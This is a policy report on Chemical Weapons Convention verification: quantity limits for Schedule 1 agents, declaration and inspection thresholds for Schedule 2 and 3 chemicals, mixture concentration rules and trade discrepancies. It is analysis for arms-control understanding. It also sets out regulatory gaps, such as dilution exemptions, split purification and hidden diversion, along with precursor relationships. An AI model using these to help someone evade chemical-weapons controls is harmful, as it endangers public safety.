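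The American paper would also have limited transfers for protective purposes to 100 grams in any 12 months. The treaty has no such limit. It requires both countries to notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer, forbids the recipient from passing the chemical to a third country, and counts the amount towards the recipient's limit of one tonne a year.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on whether anyone could make these chemicals outside the single facility. The American draft treaty of 1984 would have allowed approved establishments to make laboratory quantities for research, medical or protective purposes. The United States argued that confining all production to one site was unrealistic and would interfere with civilian work, especially in the pharmaceutical industry. Sweden was willing to consider extremely small quantities, but the Socialist Group was opposed.

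That opposition began to ease in 1987 and 1988, first over nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 agent that doctors also use against cancer. The Socialist countries accepted that drug makers could produce it elsewhere. Negotiators then discussed other Schedule 1 chemicals, in amounts from 100 grams to 10 kilograms per facility. The United States had proposed the 10-kilogram figure in 1988. US-Soviet consultations settled part of the question, and by the end of the 1989 session the rolling text contained both the 100-gram and 10-kilogram limits.

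Even with the quantities agreed, the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed over who should oversee laboratories below 100 grams. The United States wanted no international verification of these laboratories and did not want civilian research to require government approval. The Soviet Union was willing to forgo systematic inspections but wanted governments to approve and declare every laboratory. UNIDIR traces the disagreement over approval to how each side organised research. In the West, companies and universities did much of it, while in most Socialist and non-aligned countries the government already controlled it. Western governments also worried about commercial secrets. Checking research laboratories would have meant verifying that nobody was developing weapons at all, and many countries doubted that inspectors could do this.

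Delegates were debating whether to allow one laboratory for protective work, as many as 20 or an unspecified number, and whether a country with a small-scale facility should have any such laboratories. The Soviet Union would accept one laboratory if the government approved it and declared its name and location.

The United States got the exemption it wanted for civilian laboratories below 100 grams, which need no approval or declaration. Protective work outside the small-scale facility may take place at only one other site, which the government must approve and declare, as the Soviet Union had wanted. But that site may make 10 kilograms a year, a hundred times the quantity under discussion for protective laboratories in 1990. By then, delegates had dropped a proposal to allow protective production above 100 grams outside the small-scale facility, so someone must have revived it in the last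 two years of the talks.

Delegates proposed limits of 1, 10 and 100 litres for each vessel in the small-scale facility. The treaty set the limit at 100 litres per vessel and added a limit of 500 litres in total. The proposals differed by factors of ten, as did those for Schedule 2, which suggests that delegates were choosing an order of magnitude and had not worked out how much agent a research programme needs.

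The United States had also proposed a stricter class of "ultra-toxic" chemicals, with a ban on making more than 10 grams a year. UNIDIR thought the class would probably consist of toxins (poisons from living organisms) such as ricin and saxitoxin. The treaty has no such class. Ricin and saxitoxin are on Schedule 1 under the same limits as mustard gas, so an approved medical facility may make 10 kilograms of either in a year, a thousand times the proposed maximum. The simpler rule is easier to administer, but it sets the same limits for ricin and mustard gas despite their very different toxicity.

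### Saxitoxin and the Novichok agents

The first change to Part VI was the 1999 exception for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, which is 1/20,000 of the laboratory limit. The sending and receiving countries must still notify the OPCW, but they can wait until the time of transfer, and the shipments still appear in their yearly declarations. The exception changed the notification deadline but did not allow anyone to make or hold more.

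The next change added chemicals to Schedule 1. On 4 March 2018 someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and a second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. The OPCW's analysis confirmed the agent's identity, and it was not on any of the Schedules. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Executive Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, but one State Party objected within the 90-day period, so the decision went to the Conference of the States Parties.

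Russia had meanwhile made its own proposals, to which a State Party also objected. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia consulted with the three Western countries before submitting a modified version in September. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia had at first objected to the Western proposal but relented after making its own. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. They took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

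The quantity limits did not change when new chemicals, including Novichok agents, were added to Schedule 1 in June 2020. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) applies the existing Part VI rules to them. Before June 2020, a defence laboratory could have made a kilogram of a Novichok agent to test equipment without any Schedule 1 declaration. Afterwards, it could do so only at one of the two approved sites, and the kilogram counted towards the same one-tonne national limit as the country's sarin and mustard gas.

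The treaty requires 180 days' notice before a new facility opens, but it sets no deadline for declaring a facility that was already working on these chemicals when the list changed. The Secretariat worked out from the ordinary reporting calendar that governments had to declare such a facility by 2 October 2020 if its work was to continue in 2021. Facilities that were already declared and doing such work could continue while their governments updated the paperwork. The first report on past activity covered only 7 June to 31 December 2020.

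Changing the list was easier than changing a quantity would have been, although both can go through the same simplified amendment procedure. The treaty has guidelines for deciding whether a chemical belongs on Schedule 1, which the Director-General could use to evaluate the proposals, but none for deciding whether a laboratory should be exempt below 100 grams or below 50. A cut to 50 grams would also affect laboratories working with any Schedule 1 chemical, including those making nitrogen mustard for cancer research, whereas the 2019 additions affected only work on a few agents with little or no peaceful use. Even with these advantages, and after a death, the change took a year of negotiation and required a second set of additions from Russia. A proposal to list a chemical with a large commercial market would probably meet much more resistance.

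## Schedule 2: precursors that are declared by the kilogram or the tonne

Schedule 2 chemicals go into products such as inks and flame retardants and, unlike Schedule 1 agents, have no production ceiling. Part VII of the Verification Annex controls Schedule 2 chemicals through declarations and inspections, with lower thresholds for those in Part A of the Schedule than for those in Part B.

Part A lists three toxic chemicals that could themselves be used as weapons: BZ, an incapacitating agent that the treaty marks with an asterisk; amiton, an insecticide closely related to VX; and PFIB, a lung-damaging gas that is a by-product of making non-stick plastics. Part B lists the precursors, including thiodiglycol.

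| Schedule 2 chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ (Part A, starred) | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Amiton and PFIB (rest of Part A) | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Precursors (Part B) | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |

Part A chemicals have lower thresholds because an attacker could use them without doing any chemistry first. Thiodiglycol, a Part B chemical, is a solvent that would have to be converted into mustard agent. BZ has the lowest threshold, one kilogram, which contains more than a million doses because an effective dose is less than a milligram.

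The precursors in Part B all have the same thresholds, although some are much closer to a weapon than others. One entry covers a family of compounds in which a phosphorus atom carries a methyl, ethyl or propyl group, as it does in sarin and VX. The family includes both close precursors of nerve agents and ordinary flame retardants, and a plant must declare either at 1 tonne. Under the OPCW handbook's interpretation, the rest of the molecule can have any structure, but a compound falls outside the family if another atom has replaced a hydrogen in the methyl, ethyl or propyl group.

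The inspection threshold is usually ten times the declaration threshold, according to *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 3 is an exception, with thresholds of 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection. At the end of 2024, about half the declared Schedule 2 sites fell between the Schedule 2 declaration and inspection thresholds, according to the OPCW (2025).

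### What counts towards the threshold

The thresholds apply to production, processing and consumption. For national totals, the OPCW handbook compares each activity with the threshold separately. If the same rule applies to plants, the amounts are not added together, so a plant that makes 0.6 tonnes of a precursor and then consumes it has not reached 1.2 tonnes.

Only the weight of the chemical itself matters. In one of the handbook's examples, a site that consumed 12 tonnes of a 65% solution reports 7.80 tonnes. That puts it below the inspection threshold, which the full weight of the liquid would have exceeded. (Sufficiently dilute mixtures are exempt altogether.)

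The Conference of the States Parties has settled several borderline cases since 1997:

- Repackaging a chemical does not count as processing.
- Purification is part of production if it happens in the same plant, but it counts as processing if it happens in another one.
- Destroying a chemical in a waste treatment system counts as consumption. This matters for unwanted by-products such as PFIB.
- A substance that forms and disappears within a manufacturing sequence counts as production if it is stable enough to isolate, even if the plant never isolates it. Since nobody weighs such a substance, the company may calculate the amount.

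Recycling has its own rule because the same molecules can pass through a process many times. The company counts the amount in the system at the start, plus whatever it adds during the year to replace losses. A process that starts with 0.8 tonnes and has 0.3 tonnes added has consumed 1.1 tonnes for declaration purposes.

Trade and storage do not trigger a site declaration. A dealer could store 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a warehouse, five times the inspection threshold, without having a plant site to declare. The dealer's imports and exports would appear only in the national trade figures.

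The treaty applies the thresholds to each plant, but countries can be stricter. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) give the example of a site where three plants made 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a Part A chemical. No plant exceeded 100 kilograms, so under the treaty's wording the site has nothing to declare. The UK adds the three amounts and requires the site to declare 125 kilograms.

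Under the treaty's version, ten plants on one site could each consume 0.9 tonnes of a precursor, 9 tonnes in all, without a declaration. However, the handbook generally treats a single building with several production units as one plant, so a company could not create ten plants merely by installing ten sets of equipment.

When a country joins the treaty, it must declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946, whatever the amount.

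### An ink works over four years

Suppose an ink works has one plant that processes thiodiglycol, and the plant always used less than a tonne a year before Year 1. It uses 0.9 tonnes in Year 1 and 1.2 tonnes in Year 2. It expects to use 6 tonnes in Year 3, but a large order raises this to 11. In Year 4 it goes back to 0.9 tonnes.

| Year | Amount processed | What the government sends the OPCW during the year | Open to routine inspection? |
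|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 tonnes | By 1 November: forecast of 1.2 tonnes for Year 2 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 tonnes | By 1 November: forecast of 6 tonnes for Year 3 | No |
| 3 | 11 tonnes | By 31 March: report on Year 2. At least five days before the extra work: revised forecast of 11 tonnes. By 1 November: forecast for Year 4 | Yes, after the revised forecast |
| 4 | 0.9 tonnes | By 31 March: report on Year 3. By 1 November: forecast for Year 5 | Yes |

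The first declaration comes in Year 1, when the plant is still below the threshold, because the company expects to exceed it the following year. The 60-day rule sets the 1 November date, which the OPCW (2025) applied to forecasts for 2026. The government does not have to report on Year 1 itself. Under the American rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites*, reports on past activity are based on the previous three calendar years, and the ink works had not exceeded a tonne in any of them.

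The large order in Year 3 would require a revised forecast even if it did not take the plant past 10 tonnes. According to the OPCW handbook, a government must report any increase in the forecast quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical, as well as any work outside the period it declared. Many of these updates arrive late, and the Secretariat often learns of the extra work only from the next year's report or during an inspection. It could learn of the extra work at the ink works as late as the following March, when the 11 tonnes of thiodiglycol might already be gone.

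In Year 4 the plant uses as much thiodiglycol as it did in Year 1, but it is now open to inspection and will remain so until the end of Year 6. The three-year rule suits an industry in which many plants switch between products. A company might make 30 tonnes of a precursor in a few weeks and then none for two years. If only the current year counted, the site would stop being open to inspection soon after each production run.

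The government should therefore continue to report on the ink works after its output falls. If it sends nothing, the Secretariat cannot tell whether the site has dropped below the threshold or the government has forgotten to report it. The handbook recommends at least listing such sites, and governments can use a voluntary form for those that have stopped the work altogether.

### The first inspection

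Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold must receive an initial inspection. The copy of the Annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets a deadline of one year after the activity "is first declared". India's guidance to companies also gives a deadline of one year from the initial declaration. This works for a plant that starts out above 10 tonnes. But the ink works first appeared in a declaration in Year 1, with a forecast of 1.2 tonnes, so on a literal reading the deadline would have passed before the site was open to inspection. It makes more sense to count the year from the revised forecast in Year 3.

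The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and British officials telephone the company as soon as they receive it, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Two to four inspectors normally come, or up to six if they plan to analyse samples. The declaration does not describe the site's manufacturing processes, so the inspectors depend on the company's opening briefing, and usually a tour, to understand them. They also need a room that they can lock and seal whenever they leave it.

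Inspectors could ask to work around the clock, but in practice they try to keep to the site's normal hours, so the 96-hour limit amounts to about four working days. The team may then take up to 24 more hours to write its preliminary report. The OPCW's totals for 2024 imply that the average Schedule 2 inspection took 18 inspector-days, equivalent to three people working for six days.

Inspectors rely mainly on records for two of the visit's three aims, confirming the declared quantities and checking that nobody has diverted the chemical to weapons. Suppose the ink works began Year 3 with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 12 tonnes and ended the year with 3. It must have used 11 tonnes. If each tonne of ink contains 400 kilograms of thiodiglycol, the company should have made about 27.5 tonnes of ink, and inspectors can compare that figure with its production and sales records. A gap of 10% would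 leave 1.1 tonnes of thiodiglycol unexplained, more than the declaration threshold for a whole plant.

Records are less useful for the other aim, finding undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, because a company that made a nerve agent would be unlikely to record it. The Annex therefore requires sampling to check for undeclared chemicals from the Schedules. Most inspections do not include sampling, however, so inspectors have to judge from the equipment, the records and what the staff tell them. The OPCW carried out 42 Schedule 2 inspections in 2024, but only six inspections at industrial sites of any kind involved sampling and analysis that year. There were 11 such inspections in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022.

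### How often inspectors return

During the first visit, the inspectors assess how much risk the site poses, which helps determine how often they return. They also draft an agreement on how later inspections will work, including their frequency and intensity, unless the government and the Secretariat agree that the site does not need one.

Under the Annex, the risk assessment covers the toxicity of the chemicals and their end products, the plant's capacity, and the amounts of the chemical and its raw materials that the site usually stores. It also covers how easily the site could switch to making toxic chemicals and filling containers or munitions with them. Stored amounts are part of this assessment even though they do not count towards the thresholds. Two ink works that each process 11 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year are equally open to inspection, but the one that keeps 10 tonnes in stock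 may pose a greater risk than the one that receives a tonne a month.

The OPCW's *Assessment of the Risk Posed by a Schedule 2 Facility* (1997) lists further signs for inspectors to consider. For a precursor, they consider the toxicity of what a plant makes from it and whether it could be used in the last step of producing a Schedule 1 agent. They look for corrosion-resistant equipment, double-walled pipes, air locks and ventilation that keeps a room below outside pressure. They also consider protective suits, antidotes, armed guards, a location near a military base, and the background and experience of the staff.

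Many of these features are also signs of a well-run chemical plant. A company that handles a corrosive, poisonous intermediate should have good seals, ventilation and protective clothing, and a careless weapons maker might have none of them. The 1997 decision therefore states that no feature or combination of features necessarily indicates prohibited work. Inspectors must also allow for climate, local safety rules and normal industrial practice. The decision does not assign weights to these factors, so two teams could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same site.

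Inspectors visit much less often than the twice a year that the treaty allows. British sites have had one inspection every three to four years on average, according to the UK government. In 2024 the OPCW visited 18% of the world's inspectable Schedule 2 sites, none of them more than once. At that rate, inspectors would visit each site about once every five and a half years.

### National totals and trade

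Site declarations miss small users and traders, but some of their activity appears in aggregate national data. Each year a government reports how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with imports and exports broken down by country. The figures do not identify companies or individual shipments.

Since 2002 these totals have had thresholds too, so a few grams imported for research do not require a national declaration. The thresholds are the same 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms and 1 tonne, but they apply to the whole country. If ten ink works each process 0.9 tonnes of thiodiglycol, none of them has to be declared as a site, but their government must report the total of 9 tonnes. The OPCW then knows that the country is using the chemical, but not which sites are using it.

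The government can report that total only if it collects data from companies below the site threshold. The treaty leaves the method to each country. Britain sets no minimum quantity when it collects this data, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Other countries rely on customs records or export licences, which were not designed for this purpose.

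In principle, the trade figures let the OPCW check one government's declarations against another's. If one country reports exporting 20 tonnes of a chemical to another, the importing country should report the same amount. The Secretariat records a transfer discrepancy when the two figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, or when one country reports a trade above the threshold and the other reports nothing.

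In declarations for 2023, the OPCW counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between States Parties. Of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, 567 (70%) had discrepancies, which involved 89 countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives equivalent figures for 2019 of 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers (71%). The published counts combine the two Schedules. Schedule 2 accounted for about 9,300 tonnes of the trade declared for 2023, and Schedule 3 for about 569,000 tonnes.

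### Why the two sides report different amounts

A discrepancy can arise even when both governments report correctly and no chemical has gone missing. If 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol leave one country in December and reach another in January, the exporter includes the shipment in one year's total and the importer in the next, so their figures differ in both years.

Intermediaries cause similar problems. For example, if a company makes a chemical in Country A, a trader may store it in Country B and sell it to a customer in Country C. Country C may report an import from A, where the chemical was made, while B reports an export to C. The Secretariat then sees an import with no matching export and an export with no matching import. Free ports can add to the confusion, because a chemical that moves through one may never pass through the port country's customs.

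Other discrepancies come from how countries identify the chemical. One common flame retardant is a mixture of two Part B chemicals and has its own registry number. If the exporter lists the two components and the importer lists the mixture, a single shipment can appear as three discrepancies. Two chemicals can also share a customs code, and governments do not all apply the agreed concentration limits for mixtures.

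Some errors are simpler, such as confusing units. The OPCW handbook warns officials against reporting 15,000 kilograms as 15,000 tonnes, which would be about three times its estimate of annual world trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. Figures can also be misread because countries use commas and decimal points differently, and officials can mistakenly enter SWZ, the code for Swaziland (now Eswatini), for Switzerland. Many of the errors occur because traders and customs officers do not know the rules, and because governments lack the legal power to demand the data.

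Because one shipment can cause several discrepancies, the 567 cases probably involve fewer than 567 problem shipments. The high rate still weakens the trade figures as a safeguard. If someone diverted 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol in transit between two countries, the discrepancy would look much like a late delivery or a clerical error, and the Secretariat would have to find it among hundreds of innocent cases.

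### Attempts to reduce the discrepancies

In 2008 the Conference of the States Parties adopted voluntary guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements of a chemical between countries, excluding transit. They say the importer should name the country that dispatched the chemical, wherever the manufacturer was, and the exporter should name the intended destination. If everyone followed the guidelines, that would solve the problem with the trader in Country B, but not the one with December shipments.

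The Secretariat also writes each year to both governments involved in a discrepancy. The handbook sets out the steps they should take, from checking their own arithmetic to questioning companies and comparing records with the other government. In 2004 the Executive Council urged governments to respond to questions about their declarations within 90 days, but this period does not apply to transfer discrepancies, because they involve another country.

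Confidentiality makes the comparison harder. Some countries' laws prevent officials from showing trade data to another government, even when both are trying to explain the same shipment. An official who replies by ordinary email may also disclose figures that the other country has classified. The Secretariat now gives each discrepancy a reference number so that officials can discuss it without naming the chemical or the amount. Since 2017, it has also offered to pass confidential messages between governments through its secure exchange system.

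According to the OPCW (2026), only 69 of the 193 States Parties had registered for that system by April 2026. That was three more than at the end of 2024. In all, 89 countries had discrepancies in their 2023 trade, so at least 20 of them could not use the system to resolve theirs.

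## Mixtures: how dilute a chemical must be to go unreported

The Schedule 2 thresholds count only the weight of the chemical itself, so without a concentration limit they would apply even to extremely dilute mixtures. A factory that discharges 100,000 tonnes of waste water a year containing 20 parts per million of a Part B precursor handles 2 tonnes of the precursor, twice the declaration threshold. Nobody could easily make a weapon from the water, and the company might not know the precursor was there. But if the treaty exempted all mixtures, a company could avoid declaring a pure precursor by adding a little water. A tonnage threshold therefore needs a concentration threshold, a percentage below which the chemical in a mixture does not count toward the tonnage.

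The treaty's negotiators did not set a percentage below which a mixture can go undeclared. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, a US rule of July 2023, quotes the Verification Annex on this point. Under the Annex, governments must declare weak mixtures of Schedule 2 chemicals only if the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. The Conference of the States Parties was to work out the details in later guidelines for both Schedule 2 and Schedule 3.

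Ease of recovery means how much work it would take to separate the chemical from the mixture. A solvent dissolved in water may be easy to separate, while the same solvent in a hardened resin may be practically impossible to recover. Total weight matters because 5% of a 10-kilogram drum is half a kilogram, but 5% of a 10,000-tonne stream is 500 tonnes. A single percentage cutoff can only roughly reflect ease of recovery, and it does not account for total weight.

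### The 30% rule of 2000

The Conference nevertheless chose a single percentage for most chemicals. Its decision of 19 May 2000, which the OPCW handbook reprints, exempts mixtures that contain 30% or less of a Part B precursor or a Schedule 3 chemical. Governments were to apply it by 1 January 2002, nearly five years after the treaty entered into force. The decision mentions the cost and administrative work involved but does not explain the choice of 30%.

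If a mixture is above the concentration limit, the chemical in it is added to any of the pure chemical that the plant handles. In an example in the Federal Register, a plant makes 800 kilograms of pure thiodiglycol and 300 kilograms in a 32% mixture. The total of 1,100 kilograms exceeds the 1-tonne threshold, so the company must declare it. If a plant processes the same amounts but the mixture is only 25% thiodiglycol, the 300 kilograms do not count and the company has nothing to declare.

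The rule exempts some very large quantities. A plant that processed 1,000 tonnes of a 30% thiodiglycol solution would handle 300 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is thirty times the inspection threshold and enough for about 390 tonnes of mustard agent at full yield. If it handled no other Schedule 2 chemical, it would not have to make a Schedule 2 declaration. If the solution were 31% thiodiglycol, the plant would have to declare 310 tonnes.

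The same Conference was stricter about trade with countries outside the treaty. A ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them had taken effect in April 2000. On 17 May the Conference exempted packaged consumer goods and products containing 1% or less of a Part A chemical or 10% or less of a Part B chemical. A plant therefore cannot ship a 20% thiodiglycol solution in bulk to a non-member, even though the solution is dilute enough that the plant does not have to declare it.

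A percentage limit also requires a rule about where in the process to measure. If a government looked only at the concentration in the reactor, it could exempt a plant that produced a 20% mixture and then purified it to 90%. In October 2003 the Conference decided that production includes purification in the same plant, so the higher concentration counts.

This leaves a gap for Schedule 3 chemicals when a separate plant purifies them, because processing does not count towards declaration for that list. As these decisions are worded, one plant could make a Schedule 3 chemical at 20% and another could purify it to 90%, and neither would have to declare it.

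### PFIB and the dispute over Part A

The 30% rule did not cover the three toxic chemicals in Part A of Schedule 2: BZ, amiton and PFIB. The Conference wanted to set a limit for them in 2001, so it asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to study them. The Board reported in February of that year, but the Conference did not agree on a limit until December 2009.

PFIB was the main difficulty. BZ and amiton have hardly any commercial use, so few companies had reason to care about the percentage. But PFIB is a waste product of making fluoromonomers, the small fluorine-containing molecules that are linked together to make non-stick plastics. It also forms when those plastics break down under heat. Ordinary manufacturers can therefore have PFIB in their process streams without wanting or selling it.

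A small change in the limit could determine whether such a factory has to declare its PFIB. If PFIB made up 0.5% of a stream of 10,000 tonnes a year, the stream would contain 50 tonnes of PFIB annually, 500 times the declaration threshold. The factory would have to declare it under a limit of 0.1% but not under a limit of 1%.

In a cable about talks held in March 2004, the U.S. Embassy in The Hague (2004) reported that Britain, whose delegate chaired the discussion, wanted a limit for PFIB below 1%. Delegates discussed 0.1% and 0.5%. The British argued that using the same limit for Schedules 2 and 3 would defeat the purpose of ranking chemicals by risk. They also circulated a paper on the danger of PFIB being used as a weapon.

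Japan led the opposition. It already had a 30% limit in its legislation and said it would need much stronger evidence to change it. It argued that a 0.1% limit was impractical because every plant that breaks down fluoropolymers with heat produces some PFIB, and such plants would be extremely hard to identify or regulate. Japan also thought theft unlikely because PFIB is a gas at room temperature, so a thief would need gas cylinders and direct access to the process equipment. It expected anyone looking for a choking agent to prefer phosgene, which also attacks the lungs and is easier to find in industry.

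These last two arguments are reasonable about thieves but weaker about governments, because a government that controlled a fluoropolymer plant would not need to steal from it. If the availability of phosgene made PFIB unimportant, that would be a reason to move PFIB to Schedule 3, not to keep it on Schedule 2 with a Schedule 3 limit. Japan's practical objection was stronger, since a very low limit could require declarations from many factories that had PFIB only as a dilute waste.

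Germany and France also had 30% limits and were not convinced that the British paper justified such a large reduction. India rejected both 0.1% and 0.5% and, like France, doubted that companies could measure such low concentrations. The American delegation replied that firms could calculate the concentration instead, since the 2003 decision on production already allowed them to use process data or a material balance, which compares what goes into a plant with what comes out. However, a material balance that is accurate only to within half a per cent cannot show whether a stream contains 0.1% PFIB.

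The United States had not yet decided which limit it wanted. Its delegation said it would need information about the risk in order to persuade legislators to go well below 30%. According to the Embassy, the objections surprised the British, who explained afterwards that they had written their paper with the American government's internal discussions in mind.

### The same plant in different countries

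While the Conference had no limit for Part A, governments used their own. During the March 2004 talks, Germany asked each delegation to state its limit, but some did not know theirs and others had no instructions to disclose it. Among those that answered, Italy used 0.5%, Switzerland used 1%, and Japan, Germany, France and the United States used 30%.

Under these rules, a plant in Italy or Switzerland that made 2 tonnes of PFIB a year in a 5% stream would have had to be declared. It would also have been open to routine inspection, because its output was above the 1-tonne inspection threshold for PFIB. An identical plant in Germany or Japan would have had no PFIB to declare. The number of Part A sites that a country declared depended partly on its legislation, so a country that declared more sites did not necessarily make more of these chemicals.

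Different limits also cause some of the mismatches in trade figures. If a 50-tonne shipment contains 20% of a listed chemical, a country with a 30% limit reports nothing, while one with a 10% limit reports 10 tonnes. The effect is probably small for Part A chemicals because, according to the OPCW handbook, countries do not trade them in declarable quantities.

The delay may have made agreement harder, because countries that had put 30% into their own rules while waiting for a decision would have had to change those rules to accept anything lower. In April 2008, at a meeting to review the treaty, the States Parties "noted with concern" that the issue was still unresolved and urged the Executive Council to resume work on it.

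### The two-step rule of 2009

The Conference finally adopted a limit for Part A on 2 December 2009. Mixtures with 1% or less of a Part A chemical are exempt, whatever the quantity. A mixture with between 1% and 10% is exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the inspection threshold, which is 1 tonne for PFIB and amiton and 10 kilograms for BZ. Above 10%, the ordinary declaration thresholds apply.

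This compromise set the limit far below 30%, as Britain wanted, but above the 0.1% and 0.5% that Japan and India had resisted. The factory with 50 tonnes of PFIB in a 0.5% stream has nothing to declare. Unlike the 30% rule, this rule also takes account of total weight for mixtures between 1% and 10%, as the Verification Annex had suggested.

The table applies both rules to one year's production at a plant that makes the chemical in only one stream. The second column gives the total weight of a stream that contains 2 tonnes of the chemical.

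| Concentration | Stream containing 2 tonnes | 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol | 2 tonnes of PFIB | 500 kg of PFIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 tonnes | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 5% | 40 tonnes | Exempt | Declare | Exempt |
| 40% | 5 tonnes | Declare | Declare | Declare |

All the entries exceed the ordinary declaration threshold, so only the concentration rules exempt any of them. The rules differ most for the 5% stream. The plant must declare the PFIB in that stream if there are 2 tonnes of it, but not if there are 500 kilograms, and it need not declare thiodiglycol at 5% in any amount. Schedule 3 chemicals follow the same percentage rule as thiodiglycol but have a much higher tonnage threshold.

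The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied the new rule to similar cases in *Impact of Reducing the Mixture Concentration Threshold* (2011). A site that made 900 kilograms of PFIB in a 10% mixture would not have to declare it. The site would have to declare 900 kilograms at 11%, or 1,100 kilograms at 10%.

Under the two-step rule, mixtures between 1% and 10% have the same threshold for declaration and inspection. A plant with pure PFIB must declare it above 100 kilograms but is not open to routine inspection until it exceeds 1 tonne. A plant with PFIB at 5% does not have to declare it until it exceeds 1 tonne, when the plant also becomes open to routine inspection, so the OPCW gets no advance notice from declarations of smaller amounts.

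### The American limit

The 2009 decision called for governments to apply the new rule "as soon as practicable". The United States took more than thirteen years to lower its limit and has adopted only part of the rule.

A 1998 American law bars the government from imposing reporting requirements or routine inspections for mixtures with less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical. The Commerce Department could therefore have set the limit at 10%, but its December 1999 regulations set it at 30%. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the regulations, explained that it wanted to match its export controls on mixtures containing precursors. That was a reason to use 30% for the precursors in Part B, but it does not explain why the same limit applied to the toxic chemicals in Part A. The American delegation in The Hague seems to have confused the two limits in 2004, when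 it told the other countries that the law required 30%.

In July 2011 the Bureau asked companies for comments on adopting the two-step rule, and noted that going below 10% would require Congress to amend the law. Congress did not do so, and on 3 July 2023 the Bureau lowered the limit for Part A from 30% to 10%, the lowest the law allowed, and left Part B at 30%.

In revising the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) had already adopted the Conference's lower limit of 1% for Part A chemicals in trade with countries outside the treaty. The 1998 law's restriction on reporting and inspections did not prevent this change, so the main obstacle to a 1% limit for declarations was legal rather than technical.

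The 2023 rule does not estimate how many firms it affects. The Bureau expected it to impose "few, if any, new reporting obligations on any U.S. company" and to add nothing to the 762 hours it estimated for all Schedule 2 declarations. Makers of amiton and BZ already had to keep records under American arms-export rules. According to the Federal Register, fluoromonomer producers, whose plants give off PFIB as waste, already face declarations and inspections for their unlisted organic chemicals, but those declarations do not report how much PFIB a plant makes.

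If the Bureau was right, the long delay probably kept few plants off the American list. The lack of a 1% step in the American rule could matter more, because PFIB is a by-product and may be quite dilute. A plant that makes 2 tonnes of PFIB in a 5% stream must be declared under the OPCW's rule but not under the American one.

The American rule also uses the percentage by weight or by volume, whichever is lower. This makes PFIB in a gas stream less likely to count, because its heavy molecules make up a smaller share of the volume than of the weight. They weigh twice as much as those of tetrafluoroethylene, the building block of the best-known non-stick plastic. A mixture of the two gases that is 18% PFIB by weight is only about 9.9% PFIB by volume, so none of the PFIB counts towards the American threshold.

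## Schedule 3: commodity chemicals and the 30-tonne and 200-tonne triggers

PFIB and phosgene are both gases that damage the lungs, but a plant has to declare PFIB above 100 kilograms a year and phosgene only above 30 tonnes, 300 times as much. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, the list for chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Four of the 17 chemicals on the list are poisons that can be used directly as weapons: phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, cyanogen chloride and chloropicrin. The other 13 are precursors, most of them compounds of phosphorus or sulfur. One of these, phosphorus trichloride, is a raw material for herbicides and flame retardants but can also be used to make nerve agents.

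The same two thresholds apply to all 17 Schedule 3 chemicals. Part VIII of the Verification Annex (the copy on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires a country to declare a plant site if any plant there made more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals in the previous calendar year or is expected to in the next. Above 200 tonnes, the site is open to routine inspection.

Past activity counts for only one year under the Schedule 3 rule, compared with three years under the Schedule 2 rule. A plant that makes 250 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride in Year 1 and then stops is open to inspection in Year 2 but not in Year 3. A plant that makes 15 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor in Year 1 and then stops is open to inspection until the end of Year 4.

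The declaration is also vaguer. It states the purpose of production but not the plant's capacity, and it gives output only as one of five ranges, the lowest from 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest above 100,000. According to the OPCW handbook, a larger output than forecast requires an update only if it moves the plant into a higher range or past a threshold. A plant that forecasts 12,000 tonnes and makes 95,000 stays in the same range, so its government does not have to report the increase.

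### How the 200 tonnes add up

The inspection threshold is "200 tonnes aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical". Britain and the United States both apply this to each chemical separately, so a site that makes 150 tonnes each of four Schedule 3 chemicals stays below it. But they disagree about which plants on the site to include in the total.

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*, a company adds up production only from plants that each made more than 30 tonnes. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) tells companies to add up production from every plant on the site. In one of its examples, three plants make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes, and the company must declare the site because the total is 40 tonnes. An American company with the same three plants would have nothing to declare, because none of them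 made more than 30 tonnes.

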